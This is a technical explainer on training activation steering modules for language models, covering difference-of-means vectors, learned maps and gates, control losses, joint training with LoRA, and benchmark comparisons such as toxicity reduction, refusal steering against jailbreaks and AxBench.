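# Training steering modules jointly with a model's weights

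## What a steering module is and what can be trained with it

A steering module is a small component inside a neural network that changes the network's internal activations to alter its behaviour. Researchers have used steering modules to make language models less toxic, less sycophantic or more ready to refuse harmful requests, and to blur particular objects in the output of image generators. The simplest module adds the same vector to every activation. More elaborate modules compute the change from the activation itself, and this computation can be learned by gradient descent. In most of this work the network's own weights stay fixed. The rest also changes the weights, either in the same training run as the module or while a ready-made module is switched on.

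### Activations, weights and fine-tuning

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called the activation, often with several thousand entries. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer or "block" has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token by itself. Each part adds its output to the activation through a "skip connection", and researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

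A module that acts after a whole block changes everything the next block receives for that token, while a module on the MLP's output changes only one term of the sum that forms the block's output. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that the MLP's output in one Llama model was between 40 and 70 percent of the size of the block's full output, depending on the layer, so they placed their own module after the block.

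Weights are the numbers in a network's matrices and bias vectors. For example, a linear step turns an input x into Wx + b, where the entries of the matrix W and the bias vector b are weights. Weights stay the same for every input until the network is trained further, while activations vary with the input. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning is further training on new data, starting from an existing model's weights. These are called the base weights to distinguish them from the parameters of an added module.

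Full fine-tuning changes all the base weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the method of Hu, Shen and colleagues in *LoRA* (2021), trains far fewer numbers. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, it learns a d × r matrix B and an r × k matrix A, with r far smaller than d or k, and the network uses W₀ + BA in place of W₀. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, an update with r = 4 on some of the attention matrices took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a fully fine-tuned copy. Papers describe W₀ as frozen because training leaves it unchanged, but LoRA in effect changes the network's weights, since the network computes with W₀ + BA.

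Gradient descent does not update a frozen parameter, but the gradient can still pass through it. Computing how the loss responds to a module at layer 5 requires backpropagating through all the later layers, which may be frozen. Training a steering module "end-to-end" means backpropagating through the network in this way, whether or not the base weights are also trained.

### A steering vector from two groups of activations

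The standard steering vector is a difference of means. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built theirs from pairs of multiple-choice questions that were identical except for the answer letter at the end. One letter stood for a behaviour such as sycophancy and the other for its opposite. They read off the residual-stream activation at the answer letter, subtracted one member of each pair from the other, and averaged the results. A version without pairs, which Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, set out, takes any group of positive examples and any group of negative ones:

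v = (mean activation of the positive examples) − (mean activation of the negative examples)

When every example has a partner, the two calculations give the same vector. Neither uses gradient descent. Panickssery and colleagues needed only forward passes through the network, and less than five minutes on one GPU.

Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations. The source set contains inputs that show the unwanted behaviour, here two rude sentences with activations (0, 2) and (2, 4). The target set contains inputs that show the wanted behaviour, here two polite sentences with activations (2, 1) and (6, 3). The means are (1, 3) and (4, 2), so the vector from rude to polite is v = (3, −1). If a new rude sentence has activation (0, 3), adding v gives (3, 2), and the later layers use this as their input. A coefficient α sets the strength, so the module computes a + αv, where a is the original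 activation. With α = 0.5 the result is (1.5, 2.5), and a negative α pushes towards rudeness.

The vector is constant in that it does not depend on the activation, but it may depend on other things. For example, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes steering vectors for an image generator. They vary by block and by stage of the generation process and contain 288,768 numbers in total, but every prompt gets the same shift at a given block and stage.

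The example shows two limits of a constant shift. First, the vector moves sentences that need no steering. It moves a polite sentence at (4, 2) to (7, 1), away from both groups. Second, the shift does not change the spread of the activations. The two rude sentences land on (3, 1) and (5, 3), which have the right mean, but their first coordinates are still 2 apart, while those of the polite sentences are 4 apart.

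### The general form: a map and a gate

A learned module can address both problems, by making the change depend on the activation and by deciding how much of the change to apply. The map T says how an activation changes. In the example, the map T(a) = (2a₁ + 2, a₂ − 1) stretches the first coordinate as well as shifting it, and it sends the two rude activations exactly onto the two polite ones. The new rude sentence at (0, 3) goes to (2, 2) instead of (3, 2). (An exact fit to two points per group says nothing about how well the map would do on other sentences.)

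The gate h is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that sets how strongly the map acts on a given token. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, combine the two by blending the original activation with the steered one:

a′ = (1 − h(a)) · a + h(a) · T(a)

At h = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at h = 1 the map applies in full. Each layer with a module has its own T and h. In DSAS, the gate is a classifier that gives values near 1 to activations resembling the source set and values near 0 to activations resembling a control set of neutral inputs that steering should not affect. If such a gate gave the polite sentence at (4, 2) a value of 0.1, the vector v would move it only to (4.3, 1.9).

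The fixed steering vector is a special case. Put T(a) = a + v and let h be the same number for every activation:

(1 − h) · a + h · (a + v) = a + hv

The constant gate acts as the coefficient α. Scaling v up gives an effective coefficient above 1, and reversing its sign gives a negative one. A module with no gate is the case h = 1.

Adding a fixed vector is also a very small change to the weights. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that adding αv to the output of a linear step Wx + b has the same effect as replacing the bias b with b + αv. They therefore describe fine-tuning, LoRA and steering vectors with one formula, in which the three methods differ in which terms they change and how many numbers that takes. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, changing the whole matrix and the bias means learning about 16.8 million numbers, compared with 65,536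 for a rank-8 LoRA update and 4,096 for a steering vector. The equivalence no longer holds once a gate depends on the activation, because no single choice of W and b can reproduce a change that is strong for some inputs and absent for others.

### Four arrangements under similar names

Authors use "joint" and "end-to-end" for different kinds of training. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) even applies "joint training" to a procedure that learns the direction and strength of a single steering vector together. There are four arrangements to distinguish.

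*Maps at several layers, frozen weights.* *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) presents LinEAS, a method that places a map after each of several layers. Each map multiplies every coordinate of the activation by a learned number and adds another, as in the example above. LinEAS trains all the maps together, whereas earlier methods fitted each one separately on its own layer. Joint training accounts for how a change at an early layer alters what the later maps receive. Only the maps are trained. The loss is a source loss, which penalises the distance between steered source activations and target activations, summed over the layers.

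*Map and gate, frozen weights.* The basic version of DSAS fits the gate separately from the map, so the gate can be added to an existing steering method. The end-to-end version learns both in one run. With the source loss alone, nothing would push the gate towards zero, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that its values settle close to 1 on all inputs. They therefore add a control loss, which penalizes any change to the activations of control inputs. A more recent system, *DIAL* (2026), also learns a direction and a strength for each token on a frozen model, but it trains the steered model's output to match, at a range of strengths, what the same model produces when an instruction is in the prompt.

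Adila and colleagues train a LoRA update and a module after every block in the same run, which they call joint adaptation. They use ordinary training on tasks such as mathematics problems, with no source loss or control loss. They constrain the module's output directions to be at right angles to those of the LoRA update, because otherwise the two tend to learn the same thing. This is the only method described here that amounts to joint weight training.

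Some methods use gradient descent to train the weights while applying fixed steering vectors, which are computed as a difference of means. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) describes KL-then-steer, which adds randomly chosen steering vectors during training and learns a LoRA update that keeps the steered model's output on harmless requests close to that of the original, unsteered model. The aim is a model that tolerates steering after deployment. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses steering only during training. The trainer adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so that the weights need not encode the trait, and then removes the vector.

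| Arrangement | Frozen | Learned | Loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps at several layers | All base weights | A scale and a shift for each coordinate, at each chosen layer | Source loss, with an optional penalty that favours fewer changes | LinEAS, by Rodríguez and colleagues |
| Map and gate | All base weights | The map and the gate at each chosen layer | Source loss plus control loss | End-to-end DSAS, by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues |
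| Module and weights | The original matrices W₀, but not the update BA | A LoRA update and a module after each block | Ordinary task loss, with an orthogonality constraint | Joint adaptation, by Adila and colleagues |
| Weights under a fixed intervention | The steering vectors and the original matrices W₀ | A LoRA update of rank 128 | Divergence between the steered model's output and the original model's | KL-then-steer, by Stickland and colleagues |

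### Why change the weights, and what it costs

The usual argument for unfreezing the weights is that ordinary training never produces steered activations. The later layers are trained on the earlier layers' normal outputs, and a strong steering vector changes those outputs. Stickland and colleagues think this is probably why vectors strong enough to improve safety also made their model, Llama-2-chat-7B, worse at answering open-ended questions. They reported that in some cases its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, fell by about one point, which they compared to halving the pre-training compute. Panickssery and colleagues had also kept their coefficients small because larger ones made the text worse. If the weights can change while the vector is applied, gradient descent can adapt the later layers to the shifted activations.

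Unfreezing the weights does not by itself remove the problem. Xu and colleagues scaled up steering vectors, LoRA updates and direct weight changes on two models, and the ability to produce coherent and relevant text declined in much the same way for all three. They suggest that activations seen in training occupy a limited region, and that any large change moves activations out of it, whether it is made through a vector or a matrix. If so, the benefit of KL-then-steer would have to come more from its loss, which explicitly compares the steered model with the original one, than from the extra trainable parameters.

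Removing a steering module from a network with frozen weights restores the original model exactly. This makes a failed module easy to undo and lets one model serve some requests with steering and others without. Joint training loses this guarantee because it changes the weights too. Switching off the module then leaves a model that differs from the original, and only testing can show by how much. Stickland and colleagues write that it is difficult to maintain their trained model's performance when steering is off. To help, they leave the steering vectors off in a fraction of the training batches.

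LoRA lessens this drawback. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA from the merged matrix recovers W₀, so anyone who has kept B and A can restore the original model, but doing so removes everything the update learned. After full fine-tuning, restoring the original model requires a saved copy of its weights. Preventative steering removes the vector after training by design, and the deployed model consists only of the changed weights.

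## The training objective: a source loss and a control loss

A steering module should change how the network processes source inputs but not other inputs. The training loss can have a term for each aim. LinEAS has only a source loss, while end-to-end DSAS adds a control loss. Both methods freeze the base weights and train only the module.

### The source loss in LinEAS

LinEAS runs every source input through the frozen layers with the maps in between. The first map changes the first layer's activation, the second layer takes the changed activation as its input, and so on. If f₁, f₂, … are the frozen layers, a source input x produces the steered activations

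s₁ = T₁(f₁(x)), s₂ = T₂(f₂(s₁)), s₃ = T₃(f₃(s₂)), …

Each map has the form T(a) = ω ⊙ a + b, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so a map on a d-dimensional activation has 2d numbers to learn. Target inputs go through the original network without the maps. Their activations stay the same throughout training because the base weights are frozen, so Rodríguez and colleagues can compute them once at the start.

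Toxic sentences aren't matched with particular non-toxic ones, so the loss compares the two groups as wholes, one coordinate at a time. For each coordinate at a given layer, it sorts the n values from the steered source inputs and the n values from the target inputs, pairs them in order, and averages the squared differences. The result is the squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average squared movement that would turn one list into the other.

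Suppose three source sentences give the values 5, 1 and 3, and three target sentences give 2, 8 and 5. Sorted, the lists are 1, 3, 5 and 2, 5, 8. The differences are 1, 2 and 3, so the distance is (1 + 4 + 9)/3 ≈ 4.67. Adding 2, the difference between the means, turns the source values into 3, 5, 7 and lowers the distance to (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. No other shift gives a smaller distance, because the target values are more spread out than the source values. Multiplying the original source values by 1.5 and adding 0.5 gives exactly 2, 5, 8, which reduces the distance to zero.

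LinEAS adds up these distances over every coordinate and every layer that has a map:

source loss = Σ (layers) Σ (coordinates) (1/n) Σᵢ (i-th smallest source value − i-th smallest target value)²

Each training step computes the gradient of this sum with respect to all the ω and b vectors and updates them together.

Treating coordinates separately reduces computation, but the loss ignores how coordinates vary together. Suppose the source activations are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the target activations are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each coordinate takes the values 0 and 1 in both groups, so the loss is zero even though no source activation matches a target activation.

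### Why maps fitted one layer at a time interfere

Lin-AcT, an earlier method from largely the same team, uses the same kind of map but fits each one separately with a formula. So does ITI-C, which shifts activations away from the boundary of a classifier. Fitting a map separately means assuming that the rest of the network behaves as it did without steering, which is no longer true once all the maps are switched on.

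If a coordinate's source values average 0, its target values average 2, and the next layer copies it, then maps fitted separately after each of the two layers both learn to add 2. When the maps run together, the first moves the average from 0 to 2, the second layer copies that value, and the second map moves it to 4, which is as far from the target as the original 0.

Fitting the maps in order avoids this error. After fitting the first map, one recomputes the activations with that map in place and fits the second map to those. In the example, the second map then learns to add nothing. However, the first map is still fitted without regard to the layers above it. Scaling and shifting coordinates rarely makes two groups match exactly, so a map usually leaves some error. Fitting in order minimises the error at each map's own layer, even if a later layer amplifies what remains. Under the summed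 loss, an error that grows in later layers increases the loss more, so gradient descent can make the match slightly worse at one layer to improve it at a later one. Rodríguez and colleagues attribute the poor generalisation of earlier methods to separate fitting, and their experiments support this mainly when there is little data.

### How LinEAS compared with other methods

In the main test, Rodríguez and colleagues trained LinEAS on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences for 1,000 steps, using all 64 sentences at every step. They steered four language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model continued 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 2,546 from Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a harder set, and an automatic classifier flagged the toxic continuations. To check whether steering damaged the models, they measured perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences (higher means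 the model predicts the text less well) and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

The comparison included four methods that leave the base weights frozen: Lin-AcT, ITI-C, CAA (the difference-of-means vectors of Panickssery and colleagues) and ReFT, which learns a low-rank change to the activations. Another method changed the weights through a LoRA update trained by reinforcement learning. It had a considerable advantage because its reward came from the same toxicity classifier that scored the test. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of toxic continuations on TET, then MMLU accuracy.

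| Method | Qwen-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.1 / 61.0 | 13.4 / 53.0 | 18.6 / 48.3 | 25.2 / 74.3 |
| CAA, all layers | 5.8 / 37.7 | 2.4 / 26.9 | 0.3 / 23.1 | 9.3 / 48.6 |
| ReFT | 18.2 / 58.8 | 11.2 / 49.0 | 10.4 / 35.6 | 20.4 / 70.4 |
| ITI-C | 18.2 / 60.9 | 7.2 / 52.8 | 15.2 / 48.5 | 20.7 / 74.2 |
| Lin-AcT | 13.9 / 60.1 | 7.8 / 52.4 | 11.1 / 47.7 | 16.0 / 73.6 |
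| LinEAS | 12.7 / 60.0 | 4.0 / 52.2 | 12.1 / 48.1 | 15.4 / 73.6 |
| LoRA, reinforcement learning | 7.9 / 60.8 | 3.5 / 52.6 | 5.1 / 47.8 | 6.6 / 74.1 |

CAA's low toxicity is weak evidence that it works, since a model that writes nonsense is rarely toxic. With CAA, DeepSeek-7B's perplexity rose from 8.5 to more than 1,000. Applying CAA only at the middle layer avoided most of the damage but hardly reduced toxicity. LinEAS lowered MMLU scores by less than one point on every model and raised perplexity by at most 0.7.

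LinEAS clearly beat Lin-AcT on Gemma2-2B. Its lead on TET was about one point or less on the two Qwen models, and Lin-AcT did slightly better on DeepSeek-7B. On all four models, the LoRA update had the lowest toxicity on TET of any method that largely preserved MMLU scores. The gap was smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, where LinEAS matched the LoRA update on Qwen-1.5B and slightly beat it on Gemma2-2B.

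These results use the best type of layer for each method, and Lin-AcT depended much more on that choice. Applied after the normalisation layers, where LinEAS did best, Lin-AcT raised DeepSeek-7B's toxicity on TET from 18.6 to 24.3 percent. At the attention output, which suited Lin-AcT, LinEAS still had lower toxicity on three of the four models. On Qwen-7B, LinEAS had 13.6 percent toxicity against Lin-AcT's 16.0, but it lost almost three points on MMLU, while Lin-AcT lost less than one.

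With 1,024 sentences per group, LinEAS lost most of its advantage. Lin-AcT had slightly lower toxicity on TET for three of the four models, for example 11.6 percent against 12.6 on Qwen-1.5B, but these differences are within the variation between runs. On the fourth model, Gemma2-2B, ITI-C had the lowest toxicity of the methods that leave the weights frozen, at 2.7 percent, compared with 3.5 for LinEAS and 6.1 for Lin-AcT. LoRA, which changes the weights, reached 1.7 percent. The caption to these results describes a large lead for LinEAS on TET, which the numbers do not support. End-to-end training seems to help most when only a few dozen sentences are available or when it is not known which layers to steer.

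LinEAS also takes longer to fit than ITI-C or Lin-AcT. With 32 sentences per group, it took 564 seconds, compared with 4 for ITI-C and 16 for Lin-AcT. The LoRA update took 5,940 seconds.

### Fewer changes and combined maps

All the maps share one loss, so a penalty can select which coordinates to change across the whole network. A coordinate is unchanged when its scale is 1 and its shift is 0. Rodríguez and colleagues penalise the absolute distance from these values, and a second penalty treats each layer's parameters as a group, which favours leaving whole layers unchanged. After each gradient step, they move every scale towards 1 and every shift towards 0 by a small fixed amount, without going past those values. If the amount is 0.1, a shift of 0.5 becomes 0.4 and a shift of 0.08 becomes 0. A coordinate stays changed only if the source loss keeps pushing its scale away from 1 or its shift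 away from 0.

On Qwen-7B, changing about 1 percent of the coordinates kept the reduction in toxicity and gave better perplexity and MMLU scores than changing all of them. Training for 100 steps had only a weak effect on toxicity, and training for 10,000 steps gradually made the model worse at other tasks, which the team attributes to overfitting.

They also tested whether maps trained separately could work together. For each of five concepts, including "elephant" and "fishing", they learned a map on Gemma2-2B from 50 generic sentences to 50 sentences about the concept. They applied two maps in succession, T₂(T₁(a)), while the model continued the words "Once upon a time", and another language model judged which concepts appeared. With a single map, the concept appeared in 82 percent of continuations for Lin-AcT and 73 percent for LinEAS. With two maps, both concepts appeared in 1.3 percent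 of continuations for Lin-AcT and 19 percent for LinEAS with the sparsity penalties. LinEAS reached 16 percent even without the penalties, so most of the gain came from joint training. When the model was instead asked to include both concepts, it did so in 17 percent of cases.

The same loss works for image generators. With 32 source and 32 target prompts per style, LinEAS and Lin-AcT scored almost the same on an automatic measure of how well the images matched the style (0.30 and 0.29). Ten people who compared the images preferred LinEAS 63 percent of the time, Lin-AcT 24 percent and ITI-C 12 percent.

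### Adding a control loss

The source loss contains no neutral inputs. LinEAS applies its maps to every input, and the small losses on MMLU and perplexity are a fortunate result that nothing in the objective guarantees. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues add a term for neutral inputs when they train the gates of end-to-end DSAS together with LinEAS maps:

loss = source loss + γ · control loss

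The control loss is simpler than the source loss because each control input can be compared with exactly the same input in the unsteered network. The loss is the squared distance between the steered and unsteered activations at each layer, averaged over the control inputs and summed over the layers. Both losses measure squared distances between activations, which makes it easier to find a reasonable weight γ.

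Without this term, the gates settle close to 1. Suppose a source activation is 0, the target is 4, and the map adds 4. With gate value h, the steered activation is 4h and the source loss is (4 − 4h)², which falls as h rises to 1. A half-open gate with a map twice as strong would give the same result, so the loss does not require h = 1, but a low gate value does not itself reduce the loss. The gate takes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, adds a constant, and applies a sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Gradient descent can open the gate on source inputs by raising the constant, which also opens it on all other inputs.

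Adding a neutral input introduces the control loss. If the gate responds identically to both inputs, both move by the same amount m, and the total loss is (4 − m)² + γm². The minimum is at m = 4/(1 + γ), which is 3.92 for γ = 0.02, 2 for γ = 1 and 0.08 for γ = 50. If the gate separates the inputs perfectly, it can move the source input by 4 and the neutral one by 0, which makes both terms zero for any γ. How much γ matters therefore depends on how well the gate can separate source inputs from neutral ones.

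Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tried nine values of γ on Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) with a sigmoid gate. Six of them appear here:

| γ | Toxic continuations on TET (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 13.65 | 60.8 |
| 0.02 | 12.3 | 14.09 | 59.9 |
| 0.1 | 12.2 | 13.88 | 60.4 |
| 1 | 12.4 | 13.77 | 60.6 |
| 5 | 12.9 | 13.70 | 60.7 |
| 10 | 13.3 | 13.69 | 60.7 |
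| 50 | 23.1 | 13.64 | 60.8 |

As γ grows from 0.02 to 10, toxicity hardly changes, and perplexity and MMLU move steadily back towards their original values. At γ = 50 the module does almost nothing. The paper states that small values of γ fail to reduce toxicity, but in its table this failure occurs at a large value. The stable toxicity up to γ = 10 is consistent with a gate that separates toxic from neutral sentences fairly well. The failure at 50 would then come from the remaining overlap, which adds heavily to the total loss when the control loss has so much weight. The team uses γ = 1 in its other experiments. The table covers only one model and one behaviour, and a behaviour that is harder to tell apart from neutral text could have a much narrower safe range of γ.

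### Choosing the control set

Whether the control set needs its own data depends on how broad the target set is. When the target is ordinary non-toxic text, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues consider the target and control sets equivalent, because acceptable text should stay as it is. In their toxicity experiments, both sets consist of 32 non-toxic sentences from the same dataset.

A narrow target requires a separate control set. In one experiment, the source set has 32 sentences about bananas and the target set has 32 refusals, such as saying that the content is against usage policy. If the refusals also served as the control set, the control loss would protect only refusals. A gate could then satisfy it by opening on every sentence that is not a refusal, and the model might refuse questions about cats. The control set therefore contains ordinary sentences on other subjects.

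The control sentences closely follow the form of the source sentences. For example, one source sentence gives the scientific name of the banana plant, and the matching control sentence gives the domestic cat's. A gate that responded to scientific names would open on both and increase the control loss, so training favours a gate that responds to bananas. If the control sentences had been unrelated to the source sentences, either gate could have fitted the data equally well.

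### Three ways to protect neutral inputs

A squared distance on activations, as in DSAS, measures changes inside the network at every steered layer, but it can miss some changes depending on what is compared. DSAS averages the activations of all the tokens in a sentence before computing either loss, because there are no labels for which tokens make a sentence toxic. Changes in opposite directions can then cancel. If steering adds 3 to a coordinate at one token and subtracts 3 at another, the average is unchanged and the control loss is zero, although the later layers receive two altered activations.

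Averaging also affects the source loss. A toxic sentence contains many harmless tokens, so its average lies closer to non-toxic text than its toxic tokens do. On Gemma 2 (2B), Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used the trained gate to sort individual tokens into toxic and non-toxic groups. The two groups' means were 2.84 times as far apart as the means of the averaged source and target sentences. A map trained on averages therefore moves a toxic token too little, which is how they explain why DSAS works better at strengths above 1.

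The squared distance also treats all directions in activation space alike, even though a large change in one direction may not affect the later layers and a small change in another may alter the answer. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) instead measures side effects by direction. For a steering step from activation h to x, the unwanted change along another meaningful feature f is f · (x − h). The method fixes how closely x should align with the intended direction, then minimizes the change in the other features. Unlike the squared distance, this requires some model of what those features are.

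A penalty on changes to the model's outputs lets activations change freely as long as the output probabilities stay close, which avoids having to decide which internal changes matter. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the original model's probability for each possible next token and q is the steered model's. If two tokens each had probability 0.5 and steering makes them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51. KL-then-steer, the method of Stickland and colleagues, trains the weights with a penalty of this kind.

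However, rare tokens contribute little to the divergence. If steering raises one token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 and lowers the others in proportion, the divergence is only about 0.01, even though that token is now 100 times more likely. If it is the first word of a harmful answer, the change could matter a great deal over many conversations. The penalty also does not capture internal changes that would alter the outputs only on inputs outside the control set.

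*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the penalty with a constraint on the map. Its module makes a model refuse harmful requests, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safety training). The base weights stay frozen, and the map has no separate gate. The map has the form a′ = a + λΔa, where Δ is a matrix and λ is the steering strength. Δa should be zero on harmless prompts and equal to a fixed refusal vector r on harmful ones.

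To do this, they first collect the activations of about 14,000 harmless prompts and find the null space, the set of directions in which these activations have no component. A matrix P keeps the part of an activation that lies in the null space and removes the rest. The map is Δ = MP, so a harmless activation becomes zero before M acts on it. They then choose M so that MP sends harmful activations as close as possible to r, with a penalty on large entries. This regression problem has an exact formula for its solution, so the fit needs no gradient descent and takes 90 seconds.

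Suppose all harmless activations in the data lie along the first axis of a plane, at points such as (1, 0) and (3, 0). P then keeps only the second coordinate. A harmless prompt at (3, 0) becomes (0, 0) and receives no steering. A harmful prompt at (3, 2) becomes (0, 2), which M can send to the refusal vector r. Every point on the first axis receives no steering, even if it was not in the data. But a new kind of harmless prompt at (3, 1) becomes (0, 1) and receives half of r.

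In a real model, harmless activations have at least a small component in almost every direction. Sheng and colleagues therefore rank directions by how strongly harmless prompts use them and typically treat the weakest 60 percent as unused. As a result, the change to harmless activations is close to zero but not exactly zero. The calculation uses only the activation at each prompt's last token, so it does not constrain activations earlier in the prompt or during the model's answer. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same constraint to models that take images as well as text.

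The constraint worked well in their own tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, average resistance to seven kinds of jailbreak rose from 48 to 92 percent, while the average score on four usefulness tests stayed at 67. Adding r to every prompt blocked all the jailbreaks but cut the usefulness score to 29. Sheng and colleagues then removed all mathematics from the harmless prompts to see whether the protection would extend to an unfamiliar subject. It mostly did, with the largest drop on Qwen2.5-7B, from 95 to 91 correct answers out of 100 school mathematics problems. They attribute this to the remaining prompts, which by their measure still covered 92 percent of the mathematics activations, compared with 97 percent before.

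Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones are a harder test. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) took harmful prompts that a given model had answered and, for each one, generated harmless prompts with the same structure and others that reused the harmful words. They refitted AlphaSteer with harmless prompts from two of the datasets that Sheng and colleagues had used, and chose its strength using held-out examples that included similar harmless prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of these similar harmless prompts that the model did not refuse fell from 97.1 to 73.8 percent, while its MMLU score fell by only 2.5 points. Most of the new refusals were on prompts with the same structure as a harmful one, so the map seems to have responded partly to a request's structure.

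Canesse and colleagues found the opposite pattern on Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B, where scores on harmless neighbours fell by only about 4 points but MMLU fell by about 10. The constraint therefore failed on different tests depending on the model, and both tests were needed to detect both failures.

The constraint is even weaker with little data. DSAS was trained with 32 control sentences, which give 32 activations. These span at most 32 of the thousands of dimensions in activation space, so almost every direction counts as unused, and Δ can act on neutral inputs that differ only slightly from those 32. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared the two methods with little data and found that AlphaSteer had a worse trade-off between toxicity and general ability than DSAS on all three models. They attribute this to overfitting, because the number of parameters in AlphaSteer's matrix grows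 with the square of the activation's size.

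## Learned maps compared with fixed steering vectors

Unlike a difference-of-means vector, a learned map is trained by gradient descent and makes a change that depends on the activation. Many papers introduce both differences at once, so it is hard to tell which one improved the results. Each can be used without the other, since gradient descent can train a constant vector and Lin-AcT fits a coordinate-wise map with a formula. All the modules compared here leave the base weights frozen, and LoRA and full fine-tuning appear only as baselines.

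### Six forms of map

Adding a constant vector, a + v, takes d learned numbers, where d is the dimension of the activation a. In Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model used in many of these experiments, d is 2,304. The coordinate-wise map in LinEAS, ω ⊙ a + b, has 2d learned numbers and computes each new value only from the old value of the same coordinate.

Low-rank maps combine an activation's coordinates. LoReFT, the main version of ReFT, changes an activation a to a + Rᵀ(Wa + c − Ra). The r rows of R are perpendicular unit vectors, and Ra gives the activation's position along each of them. The map replaces these positions with new ones, Wa + c, which it computes from the whole activation. It leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

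Adila and colleagues use a bottleneck adapter, a + W₂φ(W₁a). W₁ reduces the activation to r numbers, and W₂ turns these into a change in all d coordinates. One version uses a nonlinear function φ, and the linear version omits φ. Neither matrix has to satisfy the constraint that LoReFT places on R.

The smallest linear adapter has r = 1 and computes a + (w₁ · a)w₂. It moves activations along w₂, by a distance that depends on w₁ · a. In the earlier example, the rude sentences were at (0, 2) and (2, 4) and the polite ones at (2, 1) and (6, 3). If w₁ = (−1, 2) and w₂ = (0.6, −0.2), then w₁ · a is 0 for both polite sentences, so they don't move. It is 4 and 6 for the rude sentences, which move to (2.4, 1.2) and (5.6, 2.8). Their mean is now the polite mean, (4, 2). Adding the constant vector (3, −1) gives the rude sentences the same mean but moves the polite sentences just as far as the rude ones.

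Each of these maps needs separate training for every behaviour. Two newer forms take a written description of the behaviour as an extra input, so one module can serve many behaviours. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, train a second network, called a hypernetwork, whose output is a steering vector. It starts as a copy of the steered model without its last layers, and training changes the copy but not the steered model. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, present FLAS, which moves the activation in N small steps:

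aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + (τ/N) · u(aₖ, kτ/N, s)

Here s is the description, τ sets the strength, and u is a transformer block that computes the direction and size of each step. Since u depends on the current activation, the direction can change from step to step. If u always returned the same vector v, the steps would add up to τv, which is ordinary steering with coefficient τ.

| Map | Formula | Learned numbers per layer, Gemma-2-2B | Limitation |
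|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector | a + v | 2,304 | Same shift for every activation |
| Coordinate-wise | ω ⊙ a + b | 4,608 | Cannot combine coordinates |
| Low-rank (LoReFT) | a + Rᵀ(Wa + c − Ra) | 18,436 at r = 4 | Changes at most r directions |
| Bottleneck adapter | a + W₂φ(W₁a) | 18,432 at r = 4 | Has no constant term, so it cannot in general reproduce a fixed vector |
| Generated vector (HyperSteer) | a + H(s, x), where x is the prompt | Over 2.5 billion | Same shift at every token of a prompt |
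| Flow (FLAS) | N steps as above | 97.6 million | Several passes through an extra block for every token |

The last two modules are far larger, but their size does not grow with the number of behaviours. The figure for HyperSteer follows from Jin and colleagues' report that FLAS is less than one twenty-sixth the size of HyperSteer.

### Trained and computed maps on AxBench

AxBench, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025, is the most common test for these methods. The steered model has to answer ordinary instructions while incorporating a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

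The results that Jin and colleagues collected include each combination of the two changes. The scores are for Gemma-2-2B and then Gemma-2-9B, on concepts for which the method had training examples:

| | Constant vector | Function of the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Computed from activations | Difference of means: 0.178 / 0.322 | Lin-AcT at one layer: 0.144 / 0.270 |
| Trained by gradient descent | RePS: 0.606 / 0.892 | LoReFT: 0.722 / 0.777 |

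Training made a large difference in both columns. Making the change depend on the activation did not help the computed maps, and it helped the trained ones only on the smaller model. LoReFT also had the advantage of acting at four layers instead of one. Prompting, which asks the model to include the concept, scored 0.731 and 1.075, and LoRA scored 0.641 and 0.602.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduces RePS, which trains a vector on pairs of answers with and without the concept, so that steering favours the answer with the concept and suppression favours the one without it. Part of RePS's score comes from its loss. A vector trained with the usual loss, which only makes the example answers more likely, scored 0.788 on Gemma-2-9B, almost the same as LoReFT.

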